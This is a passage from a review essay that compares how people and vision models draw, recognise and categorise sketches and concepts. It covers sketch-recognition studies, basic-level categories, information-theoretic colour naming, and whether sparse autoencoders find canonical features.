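- **Semantic neighbour preference** measures how close in meaning the wrong answers are. For a lion, "tiger" is close and "banjo" is far. The score is near 1 if the wrong answers are mostly close ones and about 0.5 if they are random.

| Time to draw | Accuracy | Entropy | Closeness of wrong answers |
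|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

An accuracy of 19.9% for drawings that people had half a minute to make is far above chance, though it looks low. With 1,854 labels, random guessing would be right about 0.05% of the time, and accuracy was more than 50 times that even for the four-second sketches. The scoring method also lowers the figure. If someone answers "lion", "tiger" and "dog" for a drawing of a lion, only one of the three labels is right, although the person recognised the drawing.

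The closeness scores show that a sketch can fail to convey the exact concept but still convey roughly what it is. Meaning is lost gradually, from "lion" to "some sort of big animal", much as it is when prototypes merge in a learned code.

### Seventeen models and a drawing program

Mukherjee and colleagues gave the same task to 17 vision models. These models don't produce the 1,854 labels by themselves, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features for some of the sketches and tested it on the rest. The models also did better on more detailed sketches and gave more varied answers to sparse ones.

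It is more interesting to compare which sketches are hard for models and which are hard for people. A model could match people's average accuracy but recognise quickly drawn lions and fail on quickly drawn banjos, while people do the opposite. On all three measures, even the best-matching model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. One of the best was CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. Models that better predicted which sketches people would recognise also tended to better predict which sketches would confuse people.

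Part of the gap may come from the labels. The classifiers learned only from sketches of the 128 concepts, so they never gave any of the other 1,726 labels. A person could label a hurried sketch of a bull "moose", but a model could do so only if "moose" was one of the 128. The researchers therefore compared which sketches were relatively easy or hard, rather than raw accuracy. That helps, but a model with fewer possible wrong answers will still spread its answers differently than people do.

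They also tested CLIPasso, a program that sketches a photograph by adjusting a fixed number of curved strokes until CLIP's internal features for the drawing are close to those for the photograph. They had it draw all 2,048 photographs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, and asked another 1,481 people to label the results. People recognised these drawings about as often as human ones at the matching level. But the labels for CLIPasso's sketches and human sketches differed more as the sketches became sparser.

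CLIPasso resembled people least when it had to be most selective, which is the case that matters for this comparison. However, it was optimized to match one photograph, while people were trying to draw the kind of thing the photograph showed, so some of the difference may come from its goal rather than its ability. Sparse sketches also get more varied labels, and two small samples of varied labels will differ more by chance even if the sketches are equally good. Comparing one half of the human sketches with the other half would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

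### Sparse is not the same as functional

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were all English speakers in the United States and about 90% drew with a mouse or trackpad. Someone with a pencil could draw much more in four seconds.

The main limit for the question of usefulness and likeness is that every sketch had the same purpose, to be recognised, and the instructions even ruled out arrows. Time limits also determined how sparse the drawings were, whereas in the drawing games people chose how much to draw for a partner. A sparse four-second drawing of a bicycle might leave out the chain, which drives the wheel.

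A newer measure has the same limit. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, score how efficiently a sketch simplifies, using *P*, a classifier's probability for the right class, and *v*, the share of the class's typical parts that the sketch includes. The main part of the score is a reward:

reward = *P*^1.7 × ln(1/*v*) × tanh(4 ln(*P*/*v*))

The reward rises if the classifier is confident and falls if the sketch has many parts. The last factor is negative if *v* is larger than *P*, which means the sketch has too many parts for how recognisable it is. The formula then subtracts a penalty for poor recognition and squeezes the result into a range from −1 to 1. If the classifier is 99% sure, a sketch with a fifth of the typical parts scores nearly 1, and one with four fifths scores about 0.3.

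Park and colleagues applied this to six of the SEVA classes:

| Time to draw | Typical parts drawn | Probability of the right class | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 22% | 17% | −0.56 |
| 8 seconds | 31% | 37% | −0.23 |
| 16 seconds | 40% | 64% | 0.29 |
| 32 seconds | 45% | 75% | 0.43 |

Even with 32 seconds, people drew less than half of the typical parts, which was usually enough for the classifier to recognise the object. The most hurried sketches weren't the most efficient, because they left out too much. But the formula measures only economy, not whether a sketch keeps the parts that make the object work. It counts every part equally, so a bicycle without pedals or a chain would score higher than a complete one if both were equally recognisable.

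### What makes two drawings look alike

Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, showed 85 people three drawings at a time and asked which of two was more similar to the third, without stating a purpose or defining "similar". The 128 drawings of birds, dogs, cars and chairs came from the drawing games. The researchers used the answers to map the drawings, placing those that people judged similar close together, and then tested how well other information could predict the map.

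| Information used | Share of variation in the map it explains |
|---|---|
| Category (bird, dog, car or chair) | 91% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 84% |
| Parts that people had labelled | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 73% |
| VGG-19 | 63% |
| AlexNet | 56% |
| Same design as CLIP, trained on category labels | 43% |

Category predicted people's choices better than any of the five networks, and adding a network to the category, part and shape information explained at most one percentage point more. But people noticed more than what kind of thing each drawing showed. Category can settle a choice only when exactly one of the two options is the same kind of thing as the target, which happens in about 37% of random sets of three, and people agreed with each other on many of the other choices too. Within a single category, the overall shape and coarse layout of a drawing explained about half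 of the variation, and the labelled parts explained 28%.

This is close to the neutral instruction that the machine study lacked, and people seem to have relied mostly on an object's category and overall shape. But the drawings came from a game about telling objects apart, and nobody measured functional information separately, so this isn't a fair test of whether people favour function.

The networks were more useful when there was no category to recognise. In a second experiment with 64 abstract shapes, CLIP explained 79% of the variation, compared with 63% for the best of the simpler shape measures. The networks also explained some variation that those measures missed.

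The two networks with the same architecture scored 84% and 43% in the first experiment, so training can matter more than architecture. Learning from captions may help because captions describe what things are, but CLIP was also trained on far more pictures.

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, tested newer networks with drawings that are about as simple as possible, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. They used a photograph, a line drawing and a minimal drawing of each of 24 things. For each photograph, they ranked the drawings by how close they were to it in the network's features. With the best network, a version of DINOv3, the matching drawing had an average rank of 2.2, compared with 12.5 for random ordering.

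That is impressive for a network that learned mainly from ordinary images, though still short of the human rank of 1, which Pajot and colleagues assumed, reasoning that people recognise all the drawings immediately. In this test, training method was the best predictor of a network's success, and networks trained only to classify did worst. In two tests with plain geometric shapes, the amount of training data mattered most, and the best networks predicted people's behaviour better than a model built from explicit geometric rules.

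### Current models as readers of sketches

Today's vision-language models take in images and text together and answer in words, so they can hold a conversation about a picture, which none of the 17 SEVA models could do. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) found in *O3SLM* that such models still did poorly on hand-drawn sketches, and blamed a shortage of training data that combines sketches, photographs and instructions. Their own model, trained on such data, did much better at finding, counting and answering questions about sketched objects.

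Models can now also identify many of the parts in a sketch. Park and colleagues asked them which typical parts were present in a new set of 23,100 drawings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 85.5% of the time, and the best open model 81.2%. The comparison probably favours GPT-4o, because it had proposed the lists of parts, and people had to redraw any sketch if GPT-4o's caption didn't name the right object.

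A model can answer a question about a sketch correctly without using the sketch. Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave nine models a sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order someone had drawn them. The models often gave the usual human order, such as the body of a cup before its handle, most reliably for objects that people draw in a consistent order. Tests in which the researchers blanked the sketch, withheld it or swapped it for another indicated that this knowledge came from the language model. In a separate pilot test, performance at locating parts fell substantially as the pictures became sparser.

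*SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests function more directly by having models mark 1,015 hand-drawn answers to questions in geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. An answer's correctness depends on its forces, labels and connections, not on how neatly it is drawn. GPT-5 marked 78.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 83.3% for three people without special expertise. The people marked only 160 of the answers, so the five-point gap is uncertain, and several newer models have been released since GPT-5.

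The closest match to the machine study is *Perception Before Simulation* (2026), in which models had to turn sketches of mechanical systems into working simulations. This requires functional information, since the simulation fails if the model connects the parts wrongly. With Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, a staged method that first wrote down what the sketch contained succeeded with 8, 6 and 7 of 8 systems in three sets of hand-drawn sketches, while a naive method succeeded with only 2 of 8 in each set. On a larger set of 115 standard sketches, the staged method's success rate fell from 76.5% to 37.4% when the researchers removed a step that picked out the relevant types of element. Models can therefore read a mechanism from a drawing, but they do much better when made to identify the parts before working out what those parts do.

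Sometimes a drawing doesn't show an object's function. *When Drawing Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a designer's sketch of a toaster with compartments for jam and other toppings. Given only the sketch, a model produced a toaster with jars next to it. When it also had the designer's spoken comments, it built the compartments into the toaster. People can miss an object's function too, as they did with some of the explanatory drawings of machines.

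### Current models as drawers

The best recent evidence on how models draw comes from *PainterBench*, a test of originality. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) gave 14 models a canvas with a starting shape and asked for the most original drawing that included it. The models drew with tools for lines, circles and so on, saw the result after each turn, and chose when to stop. People then rated the 2,100 drawings, along with 300 that humans had made in a similar task, without knowing that some came from machines.

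The models' drawings scored higher than people's for creativity (0.56 against 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1) but lower for recognisability (0.45 against 0.53). Eleven of the 14 models used more ink than the average person, and Claude Opus 5 used more than three and a half times as much. In one drawing, it finished a nesting bird early, then added rain for about 120 more turns until the bird was hard to make out.

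Four individual models nevertheless beat the human average for recognisability. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.73 for recognisability and 0.81 for creativity, well above people on both. All four were less economical than people, using 20% to 137% more ink. The extra ink probably wasn't what made their drawings recognisable, because ink use and recognisability were only weakly related across all the models' drawings (r = 0.10).

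When Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender told GPT-5.6 Luna that a viewer should be able to identify what it had drawn, the recognisability of its drawings rose from 0.35 to 0.52, almost the same as the human average. Telling it what to draw had a similar effect. The model could therefore make recognisable drawings, but its drawings were less recognisable without these instructions, whereas people had produced fairly recognisable drawings when the aim was originality. This suggests that people keep a viewer in mind by default, though the human drawings came from an older collection with different starting shapes.

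The models in PainterBench had no ink limit and no instruction to simplify, so the results can't show how well they would draw if they had to be brief. No published test seems to give today's leading models SEVA's limits, or to require both an explanation and a depiction of the same machine. Specialised drawing programs still have trouble with very sparse sketches. *Text to Sketch Generation with Multi-Styles* (2025) describes a program that copies the style of example sketches but often fails to produce a complete drawing if the examples are very sparse. Zooming in on the examples and repeating them helps, but also changes the sparseness the program is supposed to copy.

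Models may also have trouble judging how detailed a drawing is. In *Blueprint2CAD* (2026), five of six models labelled between 88% and 98% of engineering drawings "simple", although the set was balanced between simple and complex ones. Labels this uniform are little help in choosing a level of detail, even if the models just have a higher threshold for "complex".

The missing test should use human viewers, because automatic judges tend to reward detail. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), models rated sparse hand-drawn sketches lower than people did and polished AI-generated images higher, although they were instructed to judge only the originality of the idea. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender also tried an older scoring program, and its scores closely followed the amount of ink in the models' drawings (rank correlation 0.86). People also rated drawings with more ink as more creative, but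 the relationship was much weaker (r = 0.40).

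## Comparing the granularity of human concepts and learned codes

"Sparrow" divides things more finely than "bird", and an encoder with a prototype for each kind of bird divides them more finely than one with a single prototype for all animals. If researchers could measure human concepts and learned codes on the same scale, a birdwatcher could ask for a code about as fine as their own concepts. In the 1970s, psychologists began working on how to measure the granularity of human concepts.

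### The level people use by default

The same object can be classed as furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that one of these levels, which they called the basic level, comes first in people's thinking. It is the most general level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

They gave students names at three levels. Some students listed the attributes of each thing, and others described the movements they make when using it. A third set of students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Averaged over six groups of things, such as tools, furniture and fruit, the results were:

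| | "Furniture" | "Chair" | "Kitchen chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in common | 1.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Movements in common | 1.7 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Time to confirm a correct name | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |

Going from "furniture" to "chair" adds many attributes and movements, but going on to "kitchen chair" adds few attributes and no movements.

Rosch and colleagues explain this with cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category if it has a certain attribute. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share. Suppose every chair has a seat, a back and a way of sitting down on it, nothing else has any of these, and half of all chairs are kitchen chairs. Each attribute then has a cue validity of 1 for "chair", so "chair" scores 3. Each has a cue validity of 0.5 for "kitchen chair", which makes 1.5, and a hard seat that only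 kitchen chairs have adds 1, for a total of 2.5. "Furniture" scores 0 if its members share no attributes.

Across the six groups, only ten attributes applied at the most general level, and seven of them described a general function. At the middle level, people mostly added nouns and adjectives describing things such as parts and visible qualities. So as these categories get coarser, they lose information about appearance faster than information about function, as we would expect if the claim about usefulness is right. But ten attributes are very little evidence, and they come from lists of words rather than pictures.

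The basic level was also a strong default. When students wrote down names for pictures, 1,595 of 1,618 answers were at this level. That hardly changed when the set included two kinds of chair, so that "chair" no longer distinguished the pictures. People in the drawing games added detail when the alternatives looked alike, but they had a partner who needed it, while these students had no such partner.

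For these students, "bird" and "tree" were basic, not "sparrow" and "oak" as Rosch and colleagues had expected from anthropologists' work on plant and animal names. People listed 14 attributes for birds in general and only about two more for a particular kind of bird. The researchers wondered whether the basic level would be lower for an expert.

### What experts see first

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each person worked with both kinds of animal, so the experts in one field served as novices in the other. In their own field, they used specific names such as "robin" or "beagle" for 57% of pictures, compared with 21% in the other field. They also confirmed specific names much faster in their own field:

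| | Specific name | "Dog" or "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 ms | 737 ms |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 ms | 616 ms |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms |

The type of expertise mattered too. Bird experts gave specific names to 74% of birds, but dog experts did so for only 40% of dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest this is because birdwatchers mostly identify species, while dog experts tend to handle and train one or two breeds.

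They don't conclude that experts have a finer basic level. "Dog" is still the most general level at which the animals have a similar shape, even for someone who recognises a beagle just as quickly. Shape similarity and recognition speed picked out the same level for students, but not for experts. Someone comparing a code with "the human level" therefore has to say which measure they mean.

A person's concepts can also be more specific for some things than for others. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that someone who owns a collie may call it a collie but call a dog of any other breed a dog. They also cite research on the Tzeltal Maya, who usually identify plants at the level of "oak" and whose children learn such names before more general ones.

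### Colour words in bits

Basic and specific levels rank concepts but don't measure how coarse they are, so they can't show whether one person's "bird" is as coarse as another's "tree". In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) measured the granularity of colour words in bits. They used a survey in which speakers of 110 languages named 330 colour chips, along with similar data for American English.

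In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener uses the word to imagine the colour. Complexity is the amount of information the word carries about the speaker's colour. This isn't the same as the number of words. If a language has four colour words, each covering a quarter of the colours people talk about, a word carries two bits. If one word covers 85% and the others 5% each, a word carries only about 0.85 bits on average. (Both figures assume that speakers always use the same word for the same colour.)

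The researchers used the information bottleneck to calculate the best possible set of colour words for each trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Real languages came close to these optimal sets, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. Their categories also looked much like the calculated ones. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to names for animals and artefacts.

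"Accuracy" here means how well the listener's idea of the colour matches the speaker's. The model places colours in a space where distance follows perceived difference, so confusing red with green is a larger error than confusing red with orange, whatever the listener wants to do. A word that separated ripe berries from unripe ones but lumped together very different colours would score badly. This measure is closer to fidelity to what people perceive, rather than to pixels, than to usefulness for a task. People's needs affect the model only through how often they talk about each colour, and the researchers assumed the same frequencies for every language. The result is good evidence that colour words compress perception efficiently, but it doesn't show that people put usefulness before likeness.

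A network can also reach a similar balance through the demands of its own task. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' trade-off between accuracy and complexity was strikingly similar to that of human languages, and it depended on their having to use discrete symbols. The researchers conclude that this efficiency doesn't require specifically human biology.

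### Finding the odd one out

Researchers can ask people and networks the same questions at several levels of abstraction instead of measuring granularity in bits. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) showed 473 people sets of three images and asked which was the odd one out. Some sets contained broadly different things, others required fine distinctions within one category, and a third type tested whether people and networks could find the boundary between categories.

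For the networks, the odd one out was the image left after pairing the two with the most similar codes. The table shows how often one person, or a network, chose the same image as most people, which guessing would do 33% of the time.

| Type of set | One person | Networks at first | After training on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 61.9% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Same category | 65.9% | 46–58%, one at 63% | 59–63% |
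| Category boundary | 89.2% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

The networks were fairly good at category boundaries, and some did as well as people. They were much worse at capturing how categories relate to each other. In one network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two systems can therefore have the same categories but arrange them very differently.

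To correct this, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted a large vision network until it predicted people's odd-one-out choices for photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They then used this "teacher" network to generate odd-one-out choices for many new sets of images, and trained other networks to reproduce them. After this training, the networks represented the lizards as closer to other animals.

The networks' 66–69% on broadly different things means they agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did, on questions where people disagreed a lot. It doesn't mean they understand these relationships better than people. The training also favoured broad categories, because each set contained two images from one of the teacher's clusters and one from another. Still, the networks applied what they had learned to human judgements that weren't part of their training.

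### Do language models compress better than people?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human categories, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers grouped similar embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched those categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as good as or better than models 100 times larger.

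The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so "robin" should be closer than "penguin" to "bird" in the model. The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.15 for most text-generating models and 0.38 for BERT. But the experimenters had asked people directly how good an example each item was, while Shani and colleagues inferred the models' ratings from distances between words. A model might give more human-like ratings if asked the same question.

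Their most striking claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two terms, and lower is better:

score = complexity + average squared distance from the centre of the category

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. The models' clusters scored better than human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people give up some efficiency to keep concepts rich and flexible.

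That would fit the idea that people simplify for use, but the comparison strongly favours the models. It measures distances between embeddings, and the clustering method, k-means, forms clusters that keep those distances small. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 2, the bat at 4 and the mouse at 12. People group the two birds and the two mammals, which gives an average squared distance of 8.5 from each animal to its group's mean. K-means puts the bat with the birds and leaves the mouse alone, which gives 2. The human grouping looks inefficient only because the model places the bat near the birds. In a space built from people's own similarity judgements, people would probably have the advantage.

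The complexity term has a similar problem, because it depends only on how many items each category contains. In the example, two pairs have a complexity of 1 bit, while a group of three and a single animal have 0.81 bits. The sizes of the human categories come from lists that psychologists drew up for their experiments, so a longer list of birds would change the measured complexity of human concepts without any change in what people think.

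The agreement score is also a poor measure of granularity, because the researchers set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories. They found no correlation between the models' scores for compression and their scores on a broad test of knowledge.

### One concept or three?

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training, so the number of entries is not a direct count of the network's concepts, even though each entry is supposed to stand for one thing. In one well-known case, a small dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text characters, while a larger dictionary for the same network had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting, and it means that it makes little sense to ask whether the network has one base64 concept or three.

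In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 entries on the language model GPT-2 small. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. Entries that improved it contained something the smaller dictionary had missed, while those that made it worse mostly repeated what was already there. The larger dictionaries contained both types, so they weren't just finer versions of the smaller ones.

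Some entries in larger dictionaries were combinations, such as one for Einstein that broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why this happens. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six entries and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine entries, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time, which reduces the penalty on active entries. Both dictionaries distinguish the same nine coloured shapes and carry the same information, about 3.2 bits if all nine are equally common, so the number of entries doesn't measure granularity in bits.

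They conclude that no dictionary size is likely to be right for every purpose, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one to suit the task. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) adds that the method can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so splitting isn't evidence that networks lack general concepts.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present the main opposing view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. (This is Kenny Peng, not Andi Peng, who led the work on encoders for clothing.) They propose that a network has a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, a general feature that disappears when it splits should come back in a still larger dictionary.

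They tested this on two large text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match at every larger size. The dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 entries were best at recovering every level of three hierarchies, including geography and species. However, some general features disappeared at some dictionary sizes and returned at others.

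These findings contradict Leask and colleagues less than they seem to. Most features of a small dictionary can survive in a larger one that also contains many combinations. The theory also assumes that features vary independently in strength. If some squares are pale blue and others deep blue, a single "blue square" entry can't reproduce them all exactly, so separate entries for colour and shape work better. If all blue squares are the same shade, the single entry works perfectly and the theory's guarantee doesn't apply. Real features probably vary this way more in some cases than in others.

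Even if Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are right, the only privileged dictionary size is the length of the complete list of features, which nobody knows. Their result is still encouraging for users, because if one large dictionary contains both "bird" and "sparrow", a person can choose a level of detail by choosing entries, without switching to a different code.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

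Two codes can have the same number of bits and divide things in unrelated ways. Suppose a garden attracts equal numbers of male and female cardinals and male and female goldfinches. One code records species and another records sex. Each carries one bit, but knowing a bird's species doesn't help predict its sex. Similarly, the "red" and "yellow" used by the birdwatcher's child aren't coarser versions of species. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore compared the boundaries of colour categories separately from their efficiency.

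People may not share a single number of concepts for a learned code to match. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, a study of speakers of Hadzane in Tanzania, the average person named 11.7 of 23 colour tiles, and the most common answer was "don't know". Each tile received about eight different names across speakers. Yet people used these different names for similar categories. Of the groups of tiles that one person called by the same name, 74% fell within a single colour category common to many languages.

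Averaging over speakers who use words differently can hide how precise each one is. In an extreme case, half the speakers call warm colours "A" and cool colours "B", and the other half do the reverse. Each person's words carry one bit of information about the colour, but the averaged language carries none. People's labels also depend on the evidence available. In SEVA, labels became less exact as sketches got sparser, although people's concepts hadn't changed.

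A code's granularity depends just as much on choices that researchers make:

- **Data:** when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries on different collections of text, only 26% to 59% of the features matched between any two.
- **Labels:** the wildlife encoder of Peng, Tucker and colleagues started by separating 1,010 species, far more finely than Rosch's students, for whom "bird" was basic.
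- **Codebook:** some of their encoders combined two or four prototypes for each image. With 1,000 prototypes, two at a time allow up to a million different codes. These encoders reconstructed images better but needed more labelled examples for a new task.
- **Random seed:** sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different features.

Peng, Tucker and colleagues use reconstruction error as a stand-in for complexity in their plots, since more detailed codes usually rebuild images better. But codes of equal complexity can have different errors. Storing a berry's skin and storing its spot each took one bit, yet the pixel errors were 5 and 13. The error also depends on the decoder, so training a better decoder for the same code would lower the error without adding information to the code. The errors for clothes and wildlife aren't comparable, because one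 is measured on pixels and the other on features from another network.

The pictures that represent prototypes can mislead when a category is too broad to have a typical look. In an experiment by Rosch and colleagues, students had to say on which side of a card a partly hidden object appeared. Hearing "chair" beforehand helped them, but hearing "furniture" didn't. People who said they could picture furniture in general reported imagining a particular piece, such as a chair, or a symbol.

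A prototype that covers all animals has the same problem. One was represented by an image of a bird in its nest, which was bound to suggest something narrower. Fine-grained codes can have this problem too. In one detailed wildlife encoder, the photograph nearest to a prototype showed an orange bird in a pine tree, so the prototype could mean orange birds or birds in trees.

### Does a code have to match human concepts?

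A learned code can be useful without matching anyone's concepts. The berries' majority value was an example. The mismatch therefore seems to matter little if the person sees only the predictor's answers.

The clothing study partly tests the case where people have to inspect the code. People who saw the new encoder's prototypes did well even with the odd groups, which match no ordinary concept. But each prototype in the right version looked like a recognisable piece of clothing, so people could build a strange group out of familiar parts. The groups therefore didn't have to match people's concepts, though the individual prototypes may have had to.

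Matching people more closely seems to help networks. After Muttenthaler and colleagues' training, networks given one labelled example per class became more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. They did not improve in the other eight, and part of the benefit may come from learning from a larger network. The tests measured how useful the codes were to a predictor, not whether people could read them more easily.

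Researchers could test the reply properly by repeating the clothing study with two encoders that are equally accurate on the new task, only one of which has learned from human judgements. People would choose a version of each and then predict which new images share a prototype. If they did equally well with both, matching human concepts would matter little. If they did worse with the unmatched encoder, its accuracy would be little help to someone checking what it has merged, such as dresses with shirts.

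Even then, the encoder has to match a particular person. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on pooled judgements and acknowledge that people and cultures differ. Bird experts, for example, listed an average of 5.1 behaviours for each kind of bird, such as where it lives and how it feeds, compared with 3.2 for the dog experts. Much of this information doesn't appear in a photograph, so an encoder trained only on photographs could divide birds as finely as a birdwatcher does but use different criteria.
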